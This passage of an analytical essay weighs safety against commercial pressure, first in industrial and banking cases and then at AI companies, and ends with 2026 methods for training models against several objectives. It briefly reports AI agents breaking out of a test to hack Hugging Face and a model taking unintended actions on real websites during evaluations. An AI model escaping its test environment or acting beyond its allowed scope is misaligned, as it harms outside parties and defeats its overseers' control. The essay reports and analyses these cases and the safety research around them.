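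Rasmussen is also sceptical of simply adding a larger safety margin, because people tend to adapt and use it up. In the same way, a developer might use cheaper safety methods to build a more powerful model. Safety campaigns work only while they keep countering the pressure to save money. He prefers to make the limit of safe operation visible and let staff practise working near it. Texas City's operators had no simulator for practising an abnormal startup.

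One weakness of the model as a scientific theory is that almost any outcome seems to fit it. A company that has an accident has drifted too far, and one that hasn't had an accident may just not have drifted far enough yet. Rasmussen also doesn't say how fast to expect a company to drift. His claim that defences decay under cost pressure before anything goes wrong is easier to test. The unfinished safety tasks and rising number of leaks at Texas City fit this claim, and investigators could check for the same pattern at plants that have never had a serious accident.

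### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Drift explains less of what happened at Wells Fargo, where staff did something clearly wrong. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of the bank's retail division opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) gives the numbers at that time as 1.5 million bank accounts and 565,000 credit cards. These are probably upper limits, since the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the total at "as many as" 2.1 million.

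A new account is normally a sign that a customer wants something from the bank. Unauthorised accounts raise the count when no customer wanted one, so the count stops being informative, as in the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. BP's injury rate, by contrast, may have been perfectly accurate, but it measured the wrong kind of safety.

The clearest warning was that the bank fired 5,300 employees over sales practices in five years, or about four every working day. Yet its board said it did not know this figure until the penalties were announced, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. So many dismissals should have suggested that the sales targets were at fault, and that firing people who cheated would do little good if their replacements faced the same targets.

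The board then investigated, and a law firm interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents for Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Financial Advisor's *Best Banker in America Blamed for Wells Fargo Sales Scandal* reports that the directors blamed a high-pressure sales culture and Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of the retail division, who had ignored how widespread the abuse was. They also found that she had kept information about the dismissals from the board. Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* describes this as part of a wider resistance to scrutiny.

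The directors had an interest in that conclusion, because a board that never received the figures looks less negligent than one that ignored them. According to a California State Assembly document, the "independent" directors were the whole board except the bank's president. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report failed to identify the root causes. The board took back or cancelled more than $180 million of executives' pay, which makes its criticism of them more credible, but not its account of its own role.

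### Safety as the leading measure at Alcoa

The American aluminium company Alcoa is the usual counterexample. Paul O'Neill became its chief executive in 1987 and made worker safety his first priority. According to an account quoted by Hicks (2025), when managers proudly told him that Alcoa's rate of injuries causing lost workdays was well below the industry average, he replied that it was not good enough.

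The rate fell from about 1.86 cases a year per 100 workers, although reports differ on how far. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) reports a fall to 0.23 during O'Neill's 13 years, while ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001) describes O'Neill showing an audience a figure of 0.14 for February 2001. The difference may come from the choice of end date. Either way, the rate fell by more than 87%. Alcoa later gave a rate of 0.121, compared with 1.8 for US industry. All of these appear to be the company's own numbers.

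The business gains are less well documented. EHS Today reports that Alcoa's market value rose from $3 billion in 1986 to $27.5 billion in 2000. Mitratech's *Alcoa and a Culture of Safety*, a software vendor's article, says net income grew more than sevenfold, but Charles Duhigg's book *The Power of Habit*, as quoted by Values Driven Achievement, puts the increase at fivefold.

Market value also overstates what shareholders gained, because a company that buys others with its own shares can increase its market value without making each share worth more. Alcoa made large acquisitions in these years. Duhigg says an investor's shares grew fivefold in value, plus dividends. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, more than quadrupled between mid-1987 and the end of 2000, so an investor in the index would have made most of that gain.

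Alcoa's record therefore shows that a company can put worker safety first and still do well. The focus on safety could plausibly have raised profits, since finding out why people get hurt can also reveal why a process wastes metal, in which case safety and output would be complements. But the record can't establish that it did, because nobody can observe what Alcoa would have earned under a chief executive with other priorities.

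O'Neill's main measure was also a personal injury rate, the kind of figure that misled BP. It may have worked better at Alcoa because he used it to find faults in the work, whereas BP's executives used it as a reason not to intervene. A low rate still would not have shown that Alcoa was safe from explosions.

### Why cases are weak evidence about causes

People choose these cases because of how they ended. Texas City and Columbia are famous as disasters, and Alcoa as a success. If most companies in an industry cut their budgets, most inquiries will find budget cuts, even if the cuts do no harm. For example, if 80 of 100 refineries reduce maintenance and accidents then happen at random, about four out of five inquiries will find that the refinery had reduced maintenance before its accident.

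The Texas City case lacks a comparison with refineries that made the same cuts and had no accident. BP's other four American refineries offer a limited one. The Baker Panel found serious process-safety problems at all of them as well as at Texas City, though staff at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state worked in a much more open and trusting environment than those at Texas City. Such weaknesses were therefore more common at BP than disasters on the scale of Texas City. They may have greatly increased the risk, but five refineries are too few to show by how much.

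Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. Eight days before the explosion, a Texas City business plan predicted that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months", but it did not predict the tower overflow that led to the disaster. The refinery had already seen 23 workers die in the previous 30 years. At that rate, if the deaths were independent of one another, the chance of at least one more was 54% over 12 months and 68% over 18 months.

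Managers also had reassuring figures. The refinery had just made a record profit, injuries were down, and maintenance spending had risen by a third, although much of the increase paid for unexpected breakdowns. The investigators conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and a search on that scale would probably turn up some alarming emails at any large refinery.

The inquiries are also not fully independent of one another. The Texas City investigators deliberately followed the approach of the Columbia inquiry, which looked beyond the technical fault to budgets and culture, so it is less surprising that both found organisational causes. Stronger evidence would come from recording budget pressure and the state of the defences at many plants in advance, then comparing plants that later had accidents with those that didn't.

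## What is known about priorities inside AI companies

Outsiders know much less about AI companies than the investigators at Texas City knew about BP, whose budgets, bonus formulas and emails they could read. Outsiders have some public commitments, a few figures that the companies chose to publish, and what staff have told the public or the press. This record shows that OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped or apparently missed safety commitments, and have both accepted delays or lost business for the sake of safety. Outsiders can't tell from it how much safety work either company would have done under less commercial pressure.

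### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, a problem it called superalignment. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

OpenAI's pledge didn't cover computing power it acquired later, so it was smaller than it sounds. To use invented numbers, if the company had secured 100 units by July 2023 and used 1,000 over the next four years, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2% of the total.

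Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving the promised 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

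OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, later added that they would delay releases if their safety standards required it. Neither reply included the amount of computing power the team had received.

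The refused requests are better evidence of crowding out than the missed 20%, since each was a decision not to give chips to safety research. But chips were scarce, and managers may have turned down other teams just as often.

OpenAI has since closed other safety teams. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, OpenAI closed three such teams in two years. The latest was the mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI dismantled it in February 2026. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, because the staff may continue it elsewhere in the company. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a reason to worry when safety researchers join product teams, where their work competes with tasks that are easier to measure.

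### Commitments that Anthropic changed

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with a framework of safety goals, risk reports and outside oversight. According to Huxiu, Anthropic said it made the change because the boundaries between risk levels had turned out to be vaguer than expected and a rigid rule for pausing was unworkable.

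A vague boundary makes such a rule hard to apply, but the company could have made the rule stricter by pausing whenever tests failed to rule out a serious danger. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Huxiu also points out that Anthropic signed contracts for computing power worth up to $517 billion within 11 months. Bills that large give a company a strong reason to avoid a pause.

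Some of the new safety goals are specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. The method had to work against the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared the goal complete in October 2026. The work is useful and has a clear test, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

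In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment.

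Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive defended the company's strategy in general terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts that there is "a real tension", because a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes but has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

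Anthropic's legal form allows it to give up some profit for safety. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. That duty doesn't require a minimum amount of safety work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

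A month later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model on its own. Both the old policy and the filing would therefore have been poor guides to its behaviour.

### Delays, restrictions and lost business

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of safety and was not reacting to an incident. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

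Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining will set it back by less than six weeks, since smaller-scale research is continuing and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capability research, although Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60. A commenter on the LessWrong post that shared the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders would need the original training schedule to determine.

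OpenAI slowed down first, in August 2026, when it paused some frontier training and introduced new safety monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were outstripping safety. At the time, Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI's pause came after its agents had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said that this incident changed how AI companies thought about safety. Because the pause followed the incident, it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would slow down before anything went wrong.

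Both companies have also restricted what they sell. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). Two months later it put a similar model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Some customers presumably got worse answers than Fable could have given. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

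Withholding a model from customers does not necessarily slow capability work. Anthropic decided not to sell a model it called "Model 2", but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic said it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release.

Customers have pushed back against some safety measures. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Reducing refusals doesn't necessarily weaken safeguards.

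Many businesses want zero data retention, meaning that the AI company keeps no copy of their prompts. Keeping copies makes misuse easier to investigate, and Anthropic decided to stop offering zero retention. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic did poorly against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic then reversed its decision. Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, cites the reversal in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* as an example of a safety policy abandoned because of competition. If he is right, this is a fairly direct case of competition crowding out safety, though Anthropic may have found other ways to detect misuse.

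Anthropic refused to back down on safety grounds in a dispute with the US Defense Department, which then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. The refusal hurt Anthropic but may have done little to change how the military uses AI.

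Other safety measures inconvenience researchers more than they reduce the company's sales. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives the company's account. Tests without internet access are safer for people outside the company but less like the work agents do for customers.

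Some Chinese developers have also accepted limits on the capability or openness of their models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and that Alibaba kept the stronger version of its latest model closed. The article also cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently by Chinese companies, in which only 3.6% (about 31) came with a safety report from the developer. Companies can do safety work without publishing a report, so the figure is a better measure of how much they disclose about safety than of how much safety work they do.

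### Published figures on computing power and staff

In September 2026 Anthropic published a rare estimate of how it divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and research led by AI systems took about 12%.

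That seems to conflict with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which said in the same month that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. But safety research may need less computing power per person. For example, if 25 of every 100 researchers work on safety and use one unit each, while the other 75 use five units each, safety research uses only 25 of the 400 units, or about 6%.

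*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's most recent figure, which is for the monitoring the company introduced in August. With that overhead, a job that used to need 100 hours of chip time would need about 120, and monitoring would account for about 17% of the total. The figure doesn't show what share of OpenAI's computing power goes to safety research, or how much of its work is monitored.

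| Figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge (2023) | Share of computing power secured by July 2023, over four years | How much the team received |
| OpenAI's 20% overhead (2026) | Extra computing power for monitoring | How much work it applies to |
| Anthropic's 6% (2026) | Share of research computing power in one week | Earlier and later figures |
| Anthropic's 100 or more staff (2026) | People moved to safety and security work | The size of the teams they left and joined |

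These figures can't be compared directly. It is also unclear from Anthropic's 6% whether safety's share was rising or falling, and a different definition of safety work could change the figure a lot. For example, training a model to ignore instructions planted by outsiders protects the public but also makes the product easier to sell, so it could be counted as safety work or product work.

No independently audited figure exists for the share of money, computing power or staff that any leading AI company devotes to safety. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published an estimate comparable to Anthropic's. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures, and Amodei says such evaluators have begun work. Proposals such as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026)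 would have companies regularly disclose how they use computing power.

### Staff accounts and press reports

In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, published in September, Mills (2026) reported that AI companies faced pressure to keep improving their models in order to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that AI can't be scaled up safely and that staff at the companies keep debating whether to stop. Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir disagreed, saying people could work out how to do it safely. Other optimists point out that companies may be liable for unsafe products, which gives them a financial reason to invest in safety.

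Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

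OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Zarkesh's letter gives the most detailed explanation of how a company whose staff care about safety can still compromise on it. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026. He argues that if employees believe their company is more responsible than its rivals, keeping it ahead can seem like the ethical choice, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. He recalls that the bar seemed very high for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind. But he also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for its delay and for moving researchers to safety work.

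Other departures are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have received his first shares. That makes a financial motive unlikely, but he had worked there for only four months, so he had little time to see its priorities change. He still considered Anthropic by far the most responsible developer, according to Huxiu. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". But Global News reports he also wanted to write and study poetry.

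Evan Hubinger chose to stay at Anthropic, but he told Coxon in a public reply that he and others there also worried that AI could kill everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Fortune (2026) quotes one person who said that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

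The public hears from an unrepresentative group of employees. Those who leave on good terms have little reason to publish a letter, while those who stay may own shares and want to protect their colleagues. Suppose 20 of 1,000 employees at one company think safety is losing out to other goals, compared with 400 of 1,000 at another. If five people resign in protest from each, outsiders can't see this difference from the number of resignations. Journalists who look for people with knowledge of a dispute may also find more critics than a random survey would.

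People also have reasons to believe their own choice was right. Zarkesh writes that he didn't recognise the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left, but someone who has given up a well-paid job may equally want to believe leaving was necessary. Leike's criticism of OpenAI also calls for some caution because he now leads safety research at Anthropic, one of its main competitors. An anonymous survey of all staff, including those on capability teams, would be better evidence than more letters.

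### What a company does with its next chip

To tell whether capability work is crowding out safety work, outsiders would need to know how a company uses each additional chip, engineer or week. Safety's current share of the total doesn't show this. Suppose a company gives safety 60 of its 1,000 chips, or 6%, then buys another 1,000. Safety's share rises to 13% if it gets 200 of the new chips and falls to 3% if it gets none.

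A pledge is also weak evidence of a company's priorities. A company might keep its promise by paying for work it would have done anyway to make its product reliable, or miss an ambitious target while spending far more on safety than before. A resignation shows that one person was no longer willing to stay, often after many decisions over months or years. It rarely shows what the company would have done if safety had cost less.

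Better evidence would come from a complete list of the occasions when safety staff asked for more time, chips or people, including what the company decided and what it did instead. The closest public examples are the chip requests that OpenAI reportedly refused, Anthropic's reversal on data retention and Anthropic's delay of pretraining. The first two decisions went against safety and the third favored it. But companies announce their own delays, while refused requests usually become public only when somebody complains, so counting the known cases can't show which outcome is more common.

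## Training and choosing models against several objectives

A company that wants a model to be capable, safe and controllable has to combine those goals, first in training and again when it chooses which version to release. The usual way of combining them can make the company overlook a good option. Several methods from 2026 avoid much of the capability loss that ordinary safety training causes, though nearly all the evidence comes from small open models.

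### Models that a weighted sum can't choose

The simplest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each goal's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose a developer has three models, with invented scores out of 100:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Total with equal weights | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

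All three are on the Pareto frontier, but no weights give B the highest total. If the weights add up to 1, B always scores 68. Moving weight from capability to safety lowers A's total and raises C's, and the two totals are equal at 70, so at least one of them is always 70 or more. A developer could try a hundred sets of weights, see only A and C, and conclude that no middle option exists.

Two other rules do select B. The developer can choose the most capable model with a safety score of at least 60, which excludes A and favors B over C. The developer can also use maximin, which selects the model whose lower score is highest.

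Both rules depend on somewhat arbitrary choices. Raising the safety requirement from 68 to 69 would replace B with C and lower capability by 18 points. Maximin depends on the difficulty of the tests. If a harder safety test lowered every model's safety score by 40 points, the models' worse scores would be 10, 28 and 50, and C would rank first under maximin, although the models hadn't changed.

The Tchebycheff method is similar to maximin but more flexible. It measures how far each model falls short of the best available score on each goal, weights those shortfalls, and selects the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. B falls short by 22 on both goals, while A and C each fall short by 40 on one, so equal weights select B. With 70% of the weight on capability, the method selects A, because A's largest weighted shortfall is 12 and B's is 15.4. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective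 Deep Learning* (2025) explains that this method can reach the whole frontier, while a weighted sum reaches only the convex part, roughly the part that bulges outwards. But the method is harder to use in training, because the goal with the largest weighted shortfall can change abruptly.

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three decision rules in which a weighted sum finds only two and the Tchebycheff method finds all three. In the simulated tasks of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the Tchebycheff method also found several solutions that weighted sums missed, but it still left gaps in the frontier with 11 sets of weights.

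The blind spot in weighted scoring matters only if the goals conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a method for improving the software that surrounds an AI agent. On one benchmark, the frontier held just two versions early in the search, and by the end one version was best on both goals, so any positive weights would have selected it.

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also criticise weighted sums because a high score on one goal can offset a severe violation on another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's separate pass marks avoid this problem.

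### A limit on harm, enforced by a price

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) built a safety limit into training. Annotators first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, so annotators don't have to weigh helpfulness against harm.

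A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, and was designed to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. The language model was then trained to maximize reward while keeping its average cost within a limit.

To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, which works like an adjustable price on harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined score as

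reward − λ × (cost − d),

where d is the limit and λ is the price. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the model to raise the combined score at the current price.
2. Raise the price if the average cost is above the limit, or lower it if the cost is below.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, gives a rule for the second step. The rule adds α × λ × (the excess cost) to the logarithm of λ, where α sets the speed of adjustment. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, λ rises to about 1.05. If the excess stays the same, λ rises by more each time.

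Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an early open model, through three rounds of this training. Human judges found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful than the original. An adjustable penalty also balanced the two goals better than a fixed one. Alpaca probably started well below the frontier, with room to improve on both goals, so these gains are weak evidence against a trade-off.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be harmless, but that was hard to enforce in training, so they limited the average cost instead. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit.

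Enforcing a limit through a penalty can't select B either, because at any fixed penalty weight the combined score is a weighted sum. If the average safety score has to be at least 60, the penalty weight settles at the value where A and C have equal combined scores. The developer could then send three-quarters of requests to A and the rest to C, for an average of 80 on capability and 60 on safety. By these averages the mix beats B, but most users would get a model that fails the requirement. A developer that wants every model it uses to meet the requirement has to check each one directly.

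### Removing the conflict from a training step

Gradient projection changes the individual steps of training instead of the final score. For each goal, a developer can calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the model's weights improves that goal fastest. Let s be the step that improves safety and c the step that improves capability. To get s·c, multiply the matching components and add the results. If s·c is below zero, the safety step would reduce capability, and projection replaces s with

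s − (s·c / c·c)c.

Suppose a model has only two weights, c is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2). Then s·c is −1 and c·c is 1, so the new step is (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). This step keeps the part of the safety step that doesn't affect capability and drops the part that would reduce capability. If s and c point in exactly opposite directions, the new step is zero, and the model makes no progress on safety in that step.

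*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, a method for models that learn several tasks at once. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear overall objective and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks.

The protection is exact only for extremely small steps. Suppose capability equals x − y², where x and y are the two weights and both start at zero. Taking a tenth of the original safety step moves the weights to (−0.1, 0.2) and lowers capability by 0.14. Taking a tenth of the projected step moves them to (0, 0.2) and still lowers capability by 0.04. Such losses can add up over a long training run.

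In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (February 2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues used projection to protect several abilities at once. They calculated gradients from small sets of general examples, recalculated them every few steps, and removed the part of each safety step that lay along those gradients. This also removes changes that would improve capability. If the first number represents the improvement in capability, their method would reduce a safety step of (1, 2) to (0, 2).

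They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 safety examples and compared projection with other ways of limiting the damage. The table shows the results for Qwen, and higher scores are better in every column. StrongReject and WildChat are safety tests.

| Training | StrongReject | WildChat | Following instructions | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | – |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 34.0% |
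| Only a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 100.0 | 69.9 | 29.4 | 26.3% |
| General examples mixed in | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 19.0% |
| Weights averaged | 73.4 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 23.9% |
| Projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 42.7% |

The headline result is that projection raised the average gain from 33.98% to 42.74% in Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% in Llama. This average is a poor summary because it is taken over the percentage changes on ten tests, so a test on which the original model scored almost nothing can dominate it. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen scored 3.33% originally, 0.53% after ordinary safety training and 3.03% with projection. That 2.5-point difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which projection raised Qwen's average. In Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole increase.

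The individual scores are better evidence. In Qwen, projection recovered nearly all the lost ability to follow instructions, with little change in safety. In Llama, it raised the instruction-following score from 43.3 to 57.7, but the WildChat score fell from 59.4 to 45.8, so part of the gain came from giving up some safety. Projection also lengthened one training stage from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general examples took longer still, at just over four hours.

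### Training only some attention heads

Goals may conflict more in some parts of a model than in others. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, January 2026) examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on as it writes. It gave each head a conflict score based on how strongly the safety and capability gradients opposed each other in that head, and on how much the model's knowledge depended on the head compared with how much its refusals did.

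They then trained only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores. Each entry below gives average capability followed by average safety.

| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Quarter with most conflict | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
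| Quarter with least conflict | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |

Most of the benefit came from training fewer heads. In Llama, training a random quarter of the heads preserved 21 points more capability than training all of them, and choosing the quarter with the least conflict added only 3.5 more. The conflict scores are still useful for identifying heads to avoid. In Qwen, training the quarter with the most conflict left the model 18 points less capable, and slightly less safe, than training the quarter with the least.

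Training only selected heads reduced Llama's loss of capability without compromising its safety, as Cai and colleagues claim for their method. However, Qwen and Mistral scored 7 and 8 points lower on safety than when every head was trained. PCGrad preserved about as much capability as head selection did, and combining the two raised Llama's capability score to 64.8, with a safety score of 89.7.

The version with every head trained was also a weak baseline. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87% to 21%, partly because it stopped working through problems. When asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes, it answered 66 without doing the arithmetic. The correct answer was 81. More careful ordinary training might have caused a much smaller drop in accuracy, leaving much less to recover.

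### Rewriting the safety examples

Developers can also change the training data without changing the algorithm. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (February 2026) has the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite is too long or turns into commentary on the task, the method keeps the original.

Training on ordinary short refusals lowered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on rewritten refusals lowered it only to 48.7%, but the model's average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% after training on ordinary refusals. Most of that difference came from jailbreak prompts. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Its reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with ordinary refusals and to 60.1% with rewritten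 ones, but its resistance to jailbreaks was 91.6% with ordinary refusals and 82.0% with rewritten ones.

Another experiment kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the share of rewritten ones from none to all. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This is good evidence that rewriting helps, but why it helps is less certain. Rewriting a fixed, very short refusal may also make it longer, so the model gets less practice in thinking briefly. That would explain why rewriting STAR-1, a dataset with more deliberate reasoning, improved the average by only 3.4 points. An experiment that held length constant could separate the effect of length from the other effects of rewriting.

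### Several safety rewards at once

*SAVeR²*, from November 2026, divides safety into four rewards. A grading model checks whether the reasoning assesses the request for harmful intent, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two are consistent, and whether the answer offers something useful. Training mixes these safety tasks with mathematics, coding and general questions, and uses projection when the safety and reasoning steps conflict.

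Training with SAVeR² raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on the paper's safety tests from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its average on five general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The same reinforcement learning algorithm with a single safety reward reached 78.7% on the safety tests and 61.8% on the general tests. However, the SAVeR² model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, so the claim that the method "effectively" eliminates the safety tax, the loss of general capability caused by safety training, is too strong.

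Removing projection lowered the model's scores by 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in coding, so projection explains only some of the advantage. Resistance to jailbreaks fell from 98.4% to 66.4% without the reward for harmless content, even though the other three rewards remained.

By default, SAVeR² adds the four rewards with equal weights. If each runs from 0 to 1, a response that scores 1 on three of them and 0.2 for harmless content gets 3.2, the same as a response that scores 0.8 on all four. Bao and colleagues criticise this kind of compensation. A minimum score for harmless content would prevent it.

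### Averaging the weights of separate models

Another approach is to train a separate model for each goal and average their weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, an equal average of the two sets it to 0.4. The developer can then try a different balance without more training.

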